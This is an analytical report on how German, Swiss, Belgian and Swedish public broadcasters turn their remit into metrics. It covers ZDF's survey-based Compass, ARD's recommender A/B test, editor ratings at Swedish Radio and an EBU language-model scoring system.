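| Usage | Total viewing time; number of people reached; market share | ZDF's own data, outside measurement companies, social media analytics |
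| Quality | Relevance to society, judged by awards, media coverage and work with civic groups | Award databases, media monitoring, partnership records |
| Quality | Trust in ZDF; diversity of people and programmes | Surveys, outside certification, statistics on contributors |
| Impact | Whether programmes inform, educate, entertain, advise and convey culture | Surveys, ZDF's audience panel |
| Acceptance | Personal value; value to society; whether ZDF is worth its share of the fee | Surveys |

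The first three levels resemble the BBC's reach, quality and impact. Instead of the BBC's value for money, ZDF measures whether people accept the price, by asking whether its value to society and to them personally makes it worth €4.69 a month to them. This combines two questions, so someone who never watches ZDF but thinks its news is good for democracy has no obvious answer.

ZDF's targets for 2023–24 were much firmer for usage than for impact. It aimed to reach more than 85% of the population each month. For quality, it aimed to provide audio description for all prime-time fiction and keep first or second place in public ratings of 24 of 32 genres. For impact, it promised only to collect survey results for the first time. ZDF had no earlier figures for comparison, so this was reasonable, but it could keep the promise whatever the results were.

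### From "educate" to a survey answer

Education is part of the remit, so ZDF made "educate" one of the five forms of impact. Four survey themes stand for it:

- learning
- understanding how things are connected
- understanding other people's situations and opinions
- being prompted to think further about a topic.

The indicator is how far people say they agree with statements on these themes. Riemann points out that, as a result, whether users feel a programme is educational matters more than whether it is educational by journalistic or scientific standards.

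The themes cover more than remembering facts, so they suit a general broadcaster better than a school test would. But people can feel they have learned something without learning much. Suppose 1,000 people watch a documentary about pensions and 700 agree that they learned from it. The viewers also answer ten factual questions before and after the programme, and their average score rises from 5.1 to 5.3. The programme would look successful in the survey even though factual knowledge had barely improved. A likeable presenter could raise the survey result without improving the test scores.

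ZDF could check whether the survey answers are a good proxy for learning by testing a random sample of people before and after selected programmes, along with a similar group who did not watch. It would not need to do this for every programme.

Another difficulty is that the people who answer surveys may not be representative of the population. In July 2023 ZDF started an online panel, ZDFmitreden, which it wanted to expand to 50,000 people. Members sign themselves up, receive about one survey a week and are not paid. ZDF weights their answers by characteristics such as gender, education and place of residence, and argued that the results would then apply to the population as a whole.

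This weighting corrects for having too many graduates, for example, but not for having too many people who like ZDF. Suppose half the people in every demographic group like ZDF, and those who do are three times as likely to join the panel as those who don't. Then 75% of the panel will like ZDF, and neither demographic weighting nor a larger panel will correct the error. ZDF also uses representative surveys, including one every six months by the research institute Forschungsgruppe Wahlen. Comparing the panel's answers with these surveys could show how far its views differ from the public's.

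### How ZDF built the Compass

Riemann interviewed seven people between February and April 2024, while ZDF was still developing the Compass. Most were managers, and one was an outside expert on media quality. The study also draws on nine documents, four of which are internal documents or the treaty. The study is good evidence of what managers intended, but it gives little evidence of how journalists used the Compass or whether programmes changed.

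ZDF created the Compass mainly to meet its legal duty to measure quality, not to counter commercial metrics. It looked at the methods of the BBC and of Dutch and Swiss broadcasters. Three outside academics advised its supervisors, but its managers made the final decision on the criteria.

They ranked indicators only within the usage level, where they put viewing time and reach first. They did not decide how much reach ZDF should give up for greater trust, or how to weigh education against entertainment. Riemann expects this to favour usage figures, which are readily available, over measures of quality and impact that take more time and money to collect.

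The same problem appeared when ZDF adapted the Compass for individual programmes. In a pilot with a few editorial teams, each programme had to state its main mission, such as informing or entertaining, its target audience and suitable usage measures. ZDF left the quality level out of the pilot, partly to keep the system simple and partly because it lacked the data. This particularly disadvantaged political programmes, whose value to society is harder to measure than their audience.

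One manager expected teams to keep reacting to poor audience figures by saying "We have to change something". Weak results could also lead ZDF to end a programme. If ZDF made such decisions without quality scores, the Compass could increase the pressure to attract viewers, even though ZDF designed it to measure much more than audience size.

### Preventing flattering numbers

The managers' main defence of the system is that agreed goals stop teams from picking whichever figure has just improved. Suppose a team can choose from six measures, each equally likely to rise or fall by chance. If the measures move independently, the probability that at least one rises is

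1 − (1/2)⁶ ≈ 98%.

Real audience measures often move together, which lowers the probability, but a team with several to choose from will still find an improvement more often than it should. If the team has to name one measure in advance, the probability falls to 50%. Outsiders could check that the team kept to its choice if ZDF published the goals before the results.

This is a good argument for choosing measures in advance, but not for choosing surveys. A team could just as well agree to improve the scores that independent coders give its programmes.

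The managers had other reasons for relying on users. One interviewee, who advised ZDF's supervisory bodies, recalled an older attitude that anything a public broadcaster made was automatically good. Surveys take the judgement of quality away from the people who made the programmes. American television stations had shown the danger of self-assessment when they labelled ordinary cartoons educational. Managers also believed that focusing on users would help the public accept ZDF and keep the broadcaster from paying too much attention to competitors.

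### What viewers can judge

Some experts in Riemann's study doubted that individuals can always assess quality or effects on society. Viewers can say whether a programme held their interest or helped them with a problem. They are less likely to notice what it left out, and they see too little of ZDF's output to judge whether that output was balanced over a year.

Even so, the Compass asks people whether ZDF's programmes strengthen social cohesion. A high score would show that ZDF has a good reputation, which matters for a broadcaster that depends on a household fee. But it would not show that ZDF had brought people closer together.

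Sascha Hölig, a media researcher, advised the Television Council on the Compass for two years. In Leibniz-HBI's *Sascha Hölig on His Work on ZDF’s Self-Regulation Declaration*, he says that the 2025–26 goals measure trust in rather general terms. However, people may believe the facts in a report but distrust how journalists chose or interpreted them. Hölig also found it difficult at times to keep track of what the Compass's many figures could show.

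The main alternative is content analysis, in which trained coders apply written criteria to programmes, as the Annenberg researchers did with children's television. Coders could check many of ZDF's standards directly, for instance by counting how often its journalists say whether a poll they report on was representative. They could also record which topics and viewpoints appear.

According to Riemann, ARD relies more on content analysis and journalistic standards than ZDF does. However, ARD Media described a representative survey as the main tool that MDR, one of ARD's regional broadcasters, uses to measure success, quality and public value. ZDF also analyses content, using software to record the age and gender of people on screen, although experts told Riemann that it paid too little attention to how programmes portray them.

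Content analysis has the opposite weakness to surveys. It can show that a report on pensions included four viewpoints, but not that anyone understood them. The results also depend on the categories used, as the labelling of guests on *NOW with Bill Moyers* illustrated.

The objection to surveys is therefore strongest for balance and social cohesion, and weaker for "educate", because ZDF wants people to feel encouraged to think further. For balance, the broadcasters could combine content analysis with surveys of whether audiences notice the range of views. Neither method can establish how a broadcaster affects public debate, which also depends on other media and on people who never watch.

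### The Media Council

The reform treaty requires performance analyses to consider how programmes affect individual opinions and public debate. The analyses must also assess balance and the range of topics and opinions, including through comparisons between ARD, ZDF and Deutschlandradio. The other criteria are accessibility, use by target groups, innovation, and how culture, education, information, advice and entertainment contribute to the remit.

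These comparisons conflict with one argument managers made for the Compass. An interviewee had praised the Compass for focusing on users because ZDF would not have to look at what ARD was doing. ZDF can still use its own indicators internally, but the law now also requires metrics that work across the broadcasters.

Nathalie Wappler, the Media Council's chair and former head of the Swiss broadcaster SRF, says in Menschen Machen Medien's *Der Medienrat macht sich Gedanken* (2026) that the council will judge balance by reliable evidence, not by a feeling or "mere perception". By that standard, a survey of whether ZDF seems diverse is not enough.

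The council's members are not bound by instructions, but the broadcasters' supervisory bodies choose four of the six, and the heads of the state governments choose the other two. The council has two staff posts and a 2026 budget of just under €583,000, about 0.02% of ZDF's budget alone. It relies mainly on data from the broadcasters and does not tell them which metrics to use. It has commissioned expert reports to assess the broadcasters' methods independently and plans to publish those reports.

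If the council finds a shortcoming, the broadcasters must discuss possible remedies with their supervisory bodies. The council then assesses what they did in its next report. It plans to publish its first report at the end of 2028, so it may not assess any remedies until about the end of 2030. *Medienrat* (2026), an article in the Swiss trade magazine Persönlich, reports that Wappler said in November 2026 that the comparable metrics the treaty requires were still missing.

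## Video recommendation at German public broadcasters: measures and a live test

Surveys of what viewers think of ZDF are too slow and too general to guide software that builds a new list of recommendations whenever someone opens an app. For their streaming services, ARD and ZDF also use measures that a computer can calculate from the lists. In spring 2025 ARD tested several recommenders on its viewers and compared them on these measures as well as on clicks.

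### Coverage, diversity and popularity bias

Coverage, which the BBC's team also looked at, counts a programme if at least one user sees it in a list:

coverage = different programmes recommended ÷ programmes available to recommend.

If a service has ten programmes and six of them appear in at least one user's list, coverage is 60%. Low coverage means the broadcaster has paid for programmes its recommender never shows. However, coverage counts a programme shown to one person the same as one shown to a million.

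Diversity describes a single list. Software turns the description of each programme into a long row of numbers, called an embedding, and compares two programmes by their cosine similarity. This is 1 if the rows point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. Then

diversity = 1 − average similarity of all pairs in the list.

Suppose a list has three programmes, and the similarities of its three pairs are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. The average similarity is 0.4, so diversity is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. A crime drama, a cookery programme and a football match could score well without any political content. The measure therefore differs from normative diversity, which measures variety against what democracy needs.

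Popularity bias is the share of recommendations that go to the most popular programmes:

popularity bias = recommendations of top programmes ÷ all recommendations.

ARD counts the most popular 2% of programmes as top programmes. If they fill eight of the ten places in a list, the list's popularity bias is 80%. A lower figure means that less familiar programmes get more of the places, regardless of their quality.

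### ARD's live test

The ARD Mediathek, ARD's video service, reaches about 2.7 million people a day. Hauck, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Public Service Media Recommendation Trade-offs with a Light Carbon Footprint*, compared three personalized models there:

- ItemKNN finds programmes that tend to attract the same viewers, and recommends those closest to what a user has already watched.
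- ALS represents every user and every programme by 600 numbers, and adjusts the numbers until they reproduce past viewing.
- Mult-DAE is a neural network that learns to reconstruct a user's viewing history from an incomplete copy.

All three models learned from up to 500 recent actions per user. ARD measured their coverage and diversity but did not train them to increase either.

Each model served 30% of users. Another 5% saw random picks from a list of highlights that editors had chosen, and the last 5% saw random picks from all the programmes available to recommend. In every group, ARD removed programmes the user had already watched and news more than 48 hours old, and recommended only the first episode of a series. The A/B test began in April 2025, lasted two weeks and covered 109,318 registered users, who received about 1.43 million recommendations.

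The table shows how often people clicked and how much of a programme they watched on average after starting it (the playback rate).

| Group | Click rate | Playback rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ItemKNN | 3.87% | 49.7% | 14 min |
| ALS | 3.60% | 45.3% | 47 min |
| Mult-DAE | 3.60% | 44.7% | 3 h 50 min |
| Editorial list | 1.20% | 32.7% | – |
| Random picks | 0.95% | 36.8% | – |

ItemKNN, the simplest model, had the highest click rate and playback rate. Its lead in playback rate was statistically significant against every other group, but its lead over the other two personalized models was small, at most about 0.2 standard deviations. Its lead over those two models in click rate was not significant. All three models had significantly higher click rates than the editorial list and the random picks.

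In ARD's earlier test on past data, a different model, Mult-DAE, had scored highest on NDCG, the ranking measure that the BBC also used, with 0.099 against 0.095 for ALS and 0.094 for ItemKNN. If ARD had relied on that result, it would have chosen the model that took longest to train and had the lowest playback rate of the three.

The second table gives the results for what ARD calls its public value metrics.

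| Group | Coverage | Diversity | Popularity bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| ItemKNN | 78.6% | 0.59 | 79.4% |
| ALS | 70.4% | 0.62 | 80.8% |
| Mult-DAE | 74.4% | 0.60 | 84.2% |
| Editorial list | 3.6% | 0.64 | 98.0% |
| Random picks | 100.0% | 0.71 | 44.5% |

Among the personalized models, ItemKNN had the widest coverage and the least popularity bias, so ARD did not have to give up engagement to do better on either. It also had the lowest diversity, but the three scores were close. Hauck and colleagues do not report significance tests for any of these measures.

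The diversity column is also problematic, because Hauck and colleagues define diversity as the average cosine similarity of the programmes in a list but treat higher scores as more diverse. Under that definition, the random lists would be the most repetitive and ItemKNN's the most varied, which is implausible. They probably calculated a distance, such as 1 minus the similarity, and described it wrongly. But they also say that the score can range from −1 to 1, which is the range of cosine similarity, so some doubt remains.

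Coverage also depends on which programmes count as available. About 45% of the random picks were among the top 2% of programmes, because ARD drew them from a pool of programmes that were already more popular than the catalogue as a whole. If the 2% refers to the full catalogue, the pool can have contained at most about 4.5% of it (0.02 ÷ 0.445). ItemKNN's coverage of 78.6% would then be no more than about 3.5% of the full catalogue. The pool is smaller than the catalogue partly because the rule about first episodes excludes most of every long series.

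ARD did not update the editorial list during the test, so the list's low coverage is weak evidence about editors in general. Editors who change their selection every day would cover more programmes and might attract more clicks.

### Why random picks score best

If higher diversity scores mean more variety, random picks did better than every other group on all three public value measures. But users clicked on fewer than 1% of them, and a broadcaster that chose programmes at random would not fulfil its remit. Coverage, diversity and popularity bias therefore cannot define public value on their own. They can reveal particular faults, such as leaving out most of the catalogue or promoting only hits.

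Combining them with engagement does not remove the problem. Suppose ARD scores each group by

S = w × coverage + (1 − w) × (click rate ÷ 3.87%),

where w is the weight of coverage and 3.87% is the best click rate. Random picks have a scaled click rate of 0.95 ÷ 3.87 = 0.245, so the two leading groups score:

- random picks: w + 0.245(1 − w)
- ItemKNN: 0.786w + (1 − w).

Random picks win when 0.214w is greater than 0.755(1 − w), or when w is above about 0.78. The other groups never win, because ItemKNN beats each of them on both measures.

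ItemKNN ranks first at any lower weight, so ARD would choose the same model with w at 0.1 or 0.7. The threshold also depends on the measure of engagement. If playback rate replaces click rate, random picks rank first once w is above about 0.55, because people who clicked on them still watched more than a third of the programme on average.

A constraint can be just as sensitive to the minimum chosen. If ARD required at least 75% coverage and then chose the group with the most clicks, it would pick ItemKNN. If it raised the minimum to 80%, only random picks would qualify. The data don't show which minimum is right, so someone with the authority to interpret the remit has to choose it and explain why.

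### Model cards and exploration at ZDF

Grün and Neufeld (2022) explain in *Translating the Public Service Media Remit into Metrics and Algorithms* that ZDF uses model cards to be open about how it turns its remit into metrics. A model card is a short document that describes a model, its data and how well it performs.

ZDF also has a public website about its algorithms. According to *Personalization@ZDF* (Grün, 2023), the site covers where ZDF uses recommenders, how they work, how ZDF measures them and their weaknesses. Alongside clicks and viewing, ZDF measures coverage, diversity, novelty and serendipity. Novelty is how often a recommender shows niche programmes, and serendipity is how often it shows something outside a user's known interests. ZDF later added a measure of popularity.

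Outsiders can learn from these descriptions what a recommender is supposed to do, which they need to know before they can check it. But ZDF writes the descriptions itself, and nobody can recalculate a coverage figure without a record of what users saw. ARD went further in one respect by publishing a dataset of real usage with its study, so other researchers can at least test models on the data.

ZDF gives its measures different importance in different parts of the service, which is reasonable because a row of new programmes has a different purpose from a suggestion of what to watch next. ZDF could state in each model card which measure will decide the next test, so that it can't choose the most flattering one afterwards. The Compass uses agreed goals to prevent such choices.

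Automatic recommendations matter at ZDF because, by 2023, they generated half of the viewing that began on the start page of its streaming service, and ZDF wanted to automate and personalize most of the service.

One of its main methods is exploration, deliberately showing programmes whose appeal is still uncertain. Suppose a popular series has had 600 clicks from 10,000 showings, or 6%, and a new documentary has had one click from 20, or 5%. A system that always picks the higher rate will stop showing the documentary, even though 20 showings are too few to judge it. A multi-armed bandit algorithm sometimes shows the documentary anyway to learn more about it. A contextual bandit also takes into account the situation, such as the type of user.

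On ZDFinfo, its documentary channel, ZDF used a bandit to fill a row of newly available programmes that editors had previously compiled by hand. It used a contextual bandit for some of the large promotional slots on the start page, aiming for variety for new users and serendipity for known ones. Those slots showed about 150 different programmes a day. They also got many clicks, but Grün linked this to their position on the page, so the clicks are weak evidence that the programmes were well chosen. ZDF was still working on the method in March 2025, when Kiltz (2025) presented it in *Contextual multi-armed bandits* at an event of the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters.

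Some of ZDF's results support ARD's finding that popularity bias can fall without reducing clicks. ZDF found that adding randomness or forcing different programmes into a list helped its business figures. *Enhancing Recommendation Quality of the SASRec Model by Mitigating Popularity Bias* (2024) describes a change to the model that suggests the next video. The model learns by comparing what a viewer watched next with programmes the viewer did not choose, and ZDF changed how it selects those programmes and how it penalizes errors. Popularity bias fell, while clicks and viewing rose. ARD's random group shows that clicks cannot keep rising as popularity bias falls, because lists of less popular programmes eventually become less relevant.

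All these measures describe what a recommender shows. VRT, the public broadcaster in the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, also measures what people watch. Its contract with the Flemish government requires a recommender that broadens users' tastes. VRT gives each user a "taste score", which rises as their viewing spreads across a fixed set of categories, mostly genres (Iordache, Martin and Johnson, 2025, *Public service algorithms*). A recommender cannot raise this score just by listing programmes that nobody watches.

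Between September and December 2022, the taste score doubled among users who had started with a low one. Some of this increase would probably have happened without the recommender, since someone who happens to watch only crime dramas in the first few weeks is likely to watch something else later. To measure the effect of the taste-broadening recommendations, VRT would need to compare these users with a similar group who didn't receive them. The Flemish media regulator noted that editors' own selections had also contributed. VRT staff told Iordache and colleagues that the duty made it harder to build a recommender that performs as well as Netflix's.

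### The mix of education, information, culture and entertainment

A recommender can score well on coverage and popularity bias while showing hardly any news. To see whether recommendations reflect the different parts of the remit, researchers have to sort programmes by purpose. In *Let Me Entertain You*, de Zoeten, Hauck and colleagues (2025) did this with 2022 data from an unnamed platform, one of Germany's largest public video platforms. They used the categories in the law that governs German broadcasters, but left out advice because it accounted for less than 1% of clicks and recommendations.

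The platform supplied 15 days of clicks and personalized recommendations, after deleting half the clicks at random to protect users' privacy. It supplied no record of its editors' recommendations, so the researchers recovered 11 days of them from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages.

| Share of | Education | Information | Culture | Entertainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos available | 24% | 42% | 16% | 18% |
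| Running time available | 27% | 22% | 20% | 31% |
| Editors' recommendations | 16% | 6% | 8% | 69% |
| Personalized recommendations | 43% | 3% | 6% | 47% |
| Clicks on editors' recommendations | 11% | 5% | 4% | 80% |
| Clicks on personalized recommendations | 38% | <1% | 8% | 54% |
| Clicks after a search | 9% | 6% | 18% | 66% |

Editors on this platform recommended more entertainment and far less education than the algorithm did, contrary to the usual worry that algorithms favour entertainment while editors protect the rest of the remit. Information made up 42% of the videos but only 6% of editors' recommendations and 3% of personalized ones.

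How serious this is depends on the comparison. De Zoeten and colleagues call recommendations unbiased if they match the mix of available videos. Entertainment's share of the editors' recommendations was almost four times its share of available videos, but just over twice its share of running time, because news items are short and films are long. The editors' 69% looks less extreme next to that year's TV schedules, where entertainment made up 57% on Das Erste, ARD's main television channel, and 54% on ZDF's. But information filled about a third of both schedules, so its near-absence from the recommendations is striking by any of these comparisons. Editors may have recommended so little of it partly because news quickly goes out of date.

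The law does not require recommendations to match the catalogue. A broadcaster could reasonably promote a few excellent documentaries more than hundreds of short clips. The categories are also crude, because each video belongs to only one. A comedy programme about the week's politics, for example, counts as entertainment even if viewers learn something from it.

The data do not establish that recommendations shape viewing more than users' preferences do. De Zoeten and colleagues draw this conclusion because people largely click on what they see, but personalized recommendations already reflect what users watched before, so comparing them with clicks cannot separate the two influences. After a search, 66% of clicks still went to entertainment. Culture received 18% of those clicks but at most 8% of recommendations of either kind, which suggests that some users wanted more of it than they were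 offered.

An A/B test could answer the question by showing a random group of users more information and culture programs and measuring what they watch. The researchers suggest testing a larger share of personalized recommendations, which might reduce the emphasis on entertainment.

This comparison works only if the broadcasters label programmes consistently. ARD, ZDF and Deutschlandradio are building shared streaming technology called Streaming OS. In their May 2026 response to ZDF's plans, D64 and its partners asked the broadcasters to commit to a common, publicly documented structure for programme data. With common labels, the Media Council could calculate the same table for each broadcaster, giving it one of the comparable metrics it lacks.

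### Learning the weights from curators

Someone still has to decide how much each goal should count. One option is to infer the weights from the choices of people who already make such decisions. Maëtz, Guillet and Cavallaro (2026), in *Contextual Scalarisation Thompson Sampling for multi-objective decisions in public media*, tried this at Radio Télévision Suisse (RTS), the French-language Swiss public broadcaster. Their system helps curators choose films for television slots, so it makes one recommendation for the whole audience rather than one for each viewer.

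Every available film gets five scores between 0 and 1, for its likely audience, diversity, novelty, strength against rival channels and how soon the broadcasting rights expire. For each slot, the system then takes these steps:

1. It describes the slot by features such as the hour, the weekday, the channel and what competitors are showing.
2. It converts these features into five weights, which are all positive and add up to 1.
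3. It multiplies each film's scores by the weights, adds up the results and shows the curator the five films with the highest totals.
4. It records whether the curator accepts a film and adjusts its parameters, so that similar choices become more or less likely in similar slots.

The second step uses the formula

w = softmax(Ux + b),

where x is the list of slot features. U and b are the parameters the system learns, and softmax is a function that turns any set of numbers into positive weights with a sum of 1. The system does not use its best estimates of U and b directly. It draws values at random from a range around them, which is wide where it has seen few similar slots and narrow where it has seen many. This is Thompson sampling, a bandit method, and here it explores different balances between goals.

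Suppose only audience and diversity mattered. A family film scores 0.9 on audience and 0.2 on diversity, and a classic scores 0.4 and 0.8. On Saturday evening the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, so the family film wins by 0.69 to 0.52. On Wednesday the weights are reversed, and the classic wins by 0.68 to 0.41. With fixed weights, the same film would win both times.

Maëtz and colleagues used two years of RTS records and tested the system on 75 past decisions. They checked how often its ten highest-ranked films included the one the curator had scheduled, and how often at least one of the ten met the curators' criteria for the slot, such as a family film on Saturday.

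| Method | Scheduled film in top ten | Suitable film in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights that vary by slot | 18.7% | 98.7% |
| LinUCB, a standard contextual bandit | 18.7% | 94.7% |
| Fixed weights agreed with curators | 20.0% | 92.0% |
| Likely audience only | 2.7% | 81.3% |
| Learned weights, the same for every slot | 1.3% | 80.0% |

The new method found a suitable film in 74 of the 75 cases, five more than the fixed weights. It found the scheduled film in 14 cases, one fewer than the fixed weights. Maëtz and colleagues write that it consistently beat LinUCB, but the two tied on finding the scheduled film. The test for a suitable film was easy to pass, since ranking by likely audience alone succeeded in 81.3% of cases. The clearest result is that learning a single set of weights for all slots worked badly, probably because it averaged over decisions with different aims.

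The method helps auditors because RTS can see how much each goal contributed to a film's total. If likely audience had a weight of 0.6 every Saturday, a supervisory board could ask whether that was acceptable. To check individual decisions, the board would need a record of the weights the system drew each time, because they vary at random.

The main risk is that the system will copy curators' habits. Maëtz and colleagues say they do not want to imitate past choices, which may have been poor or inconsistent. But the system learns from what curators accept, and both tests measure it against curators' choices or criteria. If curators have always overlooked films from a particular region, the system can leave them out too and still score well. Weights learned from the German platform's editors, for example, would probably favour entertainment heavily.

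Once the system is in use, the habit could grow stronger, because curators will often choose from the shortlist and the system will learn from those choices. RTS could limit this by having curators fill a random sample of slots without seeing a shortlist, and by asking people outside the department to judge a sample of the films the system ranked low. RTS would also need better measures of public value. Likely audience, competition and expiring rights would matter to a commercial channel too, and none of the five scores measures whether a film informs or educates anyone.

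## Swedish Radio: editors' ratings as the ranking signal

Swedish Radio (SR), Sweden's national public radio broadcaster, asks its editors directly what they value, whereas the RTS software infers what curators value from the films they accept. SR's editors rate every news item before publication, and a formula turns the ratings into a position on SR's website and in its app. The ratings are value labels, and SR uses them where most commercial recommenders use clicks.

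SR's 33 newsrooms publish about 350 audio clips a day, most a minute or two long. The clips go into some 40 playlists and web pages, including one for each of 26 local stations. Editors used to arrange every list by hand and reconsider the order whenever a story came in. Local newsrooms began using the formula instead in September 2020. A year later it covered all 33 newsrooms, according to the European Broadcasting Union magazine *tech-i* (2021).

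### Three ratings and a score

Olle Zachrison, then SR's head of digital news development, described the three ratings in 2020.

| Rating | Possible values | What editors consider |
|---|---|---|
| General news value | Extraordinary, large, standard or light | How important the story is and how many people it concerns |
| Public service value | Higher or lower | A checklist of "SR values" |
| Lifespan | Short, standard or long | How soon the story will be out of date |

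A traffic report has a short lifespan and an investigation a long one. For the public service rating, editors consider whether the story:

- comes from an area or community that SR rarely covers
- includes the voices of people it affects
- reports from the scene
- conveys strong emotions
- tells its story compellingly in sound
- grew out of contact with listeners.

News value and freshness carry the most weight, and public service value moves a clip further up the list. *Svenska Dagbladet*, a commercial newspaper, has used a similar system, in which editors gave each article a news value from 1 to 5 and a lifespan, according to the publishing technology company Twipe. SR's main addition to this approach was the public service rating.

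Zachrison gives one example of a score. An important story with high public service value and a standard lifespan might start with 25 points, enough to lead the list on a normal day. The score begins to fall at once, and a couple of hours later a new standard story will overtake it. A simple formula can reproduce this:

S = N + V − d × t

N is the points for news value, V is the points for public service value, t is the hours since publication, and d is the points lost per hour, which is smaller for stories with a longer lifespan. Apart from the 25 points, the formula and numbers are illustrative. Suppose SR publishes a major story at 8:00 with N = 18 and V = 7, and a minor one at 10:00 with N = 12 and V = 4. Stories with a standard lifespan lose 5 points an hour, and those with a long lifespan lose 2.

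| Time | Major story, standard lifespan | Major story, long lifespan | Minor story, standard lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 25 | 25 | – |
| 9:00 | 20 | 23 | – |
| 10:00 | 15 | 21 | 16 |
| 11:00 | 10 | 19 | 11 |

The minor story ranks first as soon as it appears, by 16 points to 15, unless the editor gave the major story a long lifespan. At 5 points an hour, the major story's 7 points for public service value offset 84 minutes of age. An outsider would need SR's real numbers to work out how much public service value counts in its ranking.

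Editors who disagree with the order can change the ratings. In an interview with the Hamburg Media School, Zachrison said they might do so because a story was bigger than they first thought, or because a reporter had added something to it. This keeps editors in control, but it could make the ratings harder to audit. An editor who just wants a story higher up can raise its news value, and the record will look the same as if they had reassessed its importance. A separate control for position, with a log of its use, would keep the two decisions separate.

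The system also depends on editors using the whole scale. In 2020 local desks rated most items "standard", and Zachrison acknowledged that this made the mix less dynamic. If two clips have the same ratings, the newer one ranks first, so a list of mostly standard clips is close to chronological.

### What 32,600 clips can show

SR has compared its ratings with listening figures. The Fix's *What can newsrooms learn from Swedish Radio AI strategy?* reports Zachrison's summary of an analysis of 32,600 clips, in which those with both high news value and high public service value had 30–40% higher listenership. The article doesn't say which clips SR compared them with or how it measured listenership. *Technology and values aligned* (Kocik, 2023), an article for a software company, reports 28% more "engagement" for stories with SR's public service values. It doesn't give a method either.

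One difficulty is that the ratings determine where a clip appears. Czech Radio's *Top news* (2020) describes SR's app as playing 10 to 15 clips in a continuous stream, with the option to skip. Suppose 1,000 people start a playlist and 5% of the remaining listeners leave after each clip. The first clip reaches 1,000 people and the seventh about 735, so the first has 36% more listeners even if all the clips are equally appealing. An advantage of 30–40% could therefore come entirely from position.

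Major news also attracts listeners whether or not it has special public service value. To separate the two effects, SR would have to compare clips with the same news value but different public service ratings. It could also shuffle the order of a playlist for a small random group of listeners and record which clips they skip.

The correlation is still useful evidence that audiences don't avoid this kind of journalism. If listeners strongly disliked these clips, placing them higher would probably not have put them so far ahead in listening. But if SR judged its ratings by how well they predicted listening, engagement would become the objective again.

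### Reporters adapt to the ratings

Torbjörn Rolandsson, a journalism researcher, observed work at SR between 2018 and 2023. In *From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026), he argues that the system changed the organisation mainly through its rating categories, and less through the sorting. After the launch, reporters spent less time at their desks and used sound more creatively to give listeners a sense of place and presence. SR's own evaluation also found that reporters left the office more often.

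*Managing Public Service* (2022), by Rolandsson, Andreas Widholm and Jörgen Rahm-Skågeby, describes how managers also came to treat the ratings as data about SR's internal workings. The data made it easier to check what newsrooms were doing and to standardize how they valued news, though managers had not planned these uses. By the time of the 2026 study, Rolandsson was describing a feedback loop in which managers used the data for continuous checks and interventions. According to Karlstad University's *When numbers govern the news*, Carina Tenor found that managing by numbers had quickly become standard practice across Swedish newsrooms.

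Whether the new behaviour was a success or metric gaming depends on what reporters did to earn their ratings once they left their desks. SR's stated vision is "More voices and more powerful stories for greater understanding." A reporter who visits a neglected town and interviews the people affected by a hospital closure is doing what SR wanted, while one who records some traffic noise outside the office and then reads out a press release is gaming the rating.

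A high public service rating may partly reflect how engaging a clip is. Rolandsson's dissertation, *Playlist Journalism* (2023), reports that managers used the idea of a distracted digital listener to encourage journalists to make clips shorter and add appealing environmental sounds. A commercial station would have the same reason to do this. Two of the six items on SR's checklist, strong emotions and compelling audio, could also help such a station keep its audience.

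The ratings could also lead reporters to produce better work from the scene but neglect budgets and court rulings, which offer fewer voices and sounds. SR's 2021 description of its public service values includes analysis of a difficult topic, which should reduce that risk.

Independent coders could help distinguish real improvement from gaming by assessing random samples of clips without seeing the ratings. Suppose the share of clips that desks credit with reporting from the scene rises from 30% to 50% over two years. If the coders find substantial reporting from the scene in 28% of clips at first, rising to 46%, most of the improvement is real. If their figure rises only from 28% to 31%, the desks have mostly become more generous. Coders could also count stories on subjects that earn few points, to see what reporters had given up. To find out whether the changes led to "greater understanding",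 SR would have to test what listeners learned.

### Desks that rate their own stories

SR lets local desks rate their own stories because the desks know what matters to their audiences. Zachrison also argues that this reduces the risk of metropolitan bias.

The arrangement works well for a local list, where a desk's clips compete only with one another. If the desk adds 3 points to every clip, the order stays the same. But SR also has shared lists, such as Top News, its main news playlist, which draws on all its newsrooms. There, the same 3 points would lift the desk's clips above those of desks that rate less generously. Every desk therefore has a reason to inflate its ratings, and if they all do, the ratings no longer distinguish important stories from ordinary ones.

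Desks gave many stories a "standard" rating in 2020, which suggests they were cautious at first. However, SR was then introducing the system on local lists, where desks had little to gain from rating their stories generously. No licence depends on the ratings, so SR's desks also have less at stake than the American television stations that labelled their own cartoons educational. The temptation to inflate ratings will grow if managers treat high ratings as a sign of a good newsroom.

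SR could check for inflated ratings by asking editors from other desks to rate a random sample of clips again, without seeing the original scores. If a desk gives its clips an average of 5.0 points for public service value and the outside editors give the same clips 4.2, the desk may be too generous. But the outside editors may have missed why a school closure matters so much in a small town, so SR would need to review the clips with the largest differences. The Dutch public broadcaster instead asks its audience to rate public value.

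### A language model as the rater

A language model run outside the newsrooms that produce the stories can also rate them. European public broadcasters are testing this in the Public Service Algorithm, which scores articles in A European Perspective, their shared news exchange. The exchange takes in about 2,000 stories a day, far more than a small team of editors could rate. Mel and Noir (2025) explain the method in *Public Service Algorithm* and compare several models with human editors. Both work for the European Broadcasting Union, which runs the project.

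A committee of mainly senior editors chose four values. For each value, the model receives a separate prompt with a detailed definition and five conditions worth one point each. It writes out its reasons before giving a score from 0 to 5, because models tend to answer better that way and so that journalists can check them.

| Value | Examples of what earns a point | Reliability of editors' average score |
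|---|---|---|
| In-depth analysis | An expert voice; at least two named sources | 0.94 |
| Cross-border relevance | A local or national response to a global issue; original reporting | 0.89 |
| Diversity | A focus on an ethnic or linguistic minority; personal testimony | 0.79 |
| Forward looking | A constructive approach to a problem; a way to improve everyday life | 0.75 |

According to yepnews.eu's *The Public Service Algorithm (PSA)*, editors can see the criteria and correct a score, and their corrections help improve the system. The broadcasters are testing whether the system can preselect stories for a public website.

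Explicit conditions make a score easy to explain, but they can distort the value they are meant to measure. A report earns one diversity point for focusing on an ethnic or linguistic minority, one for a disadvantaged age group or a disability, and one for a gender or sexual minority. An excellent report on housing for Roma families, with personal testimony and a full account of the effects, would earn only 3 points. To earn 5, it would have to focus on all three kinds of group.

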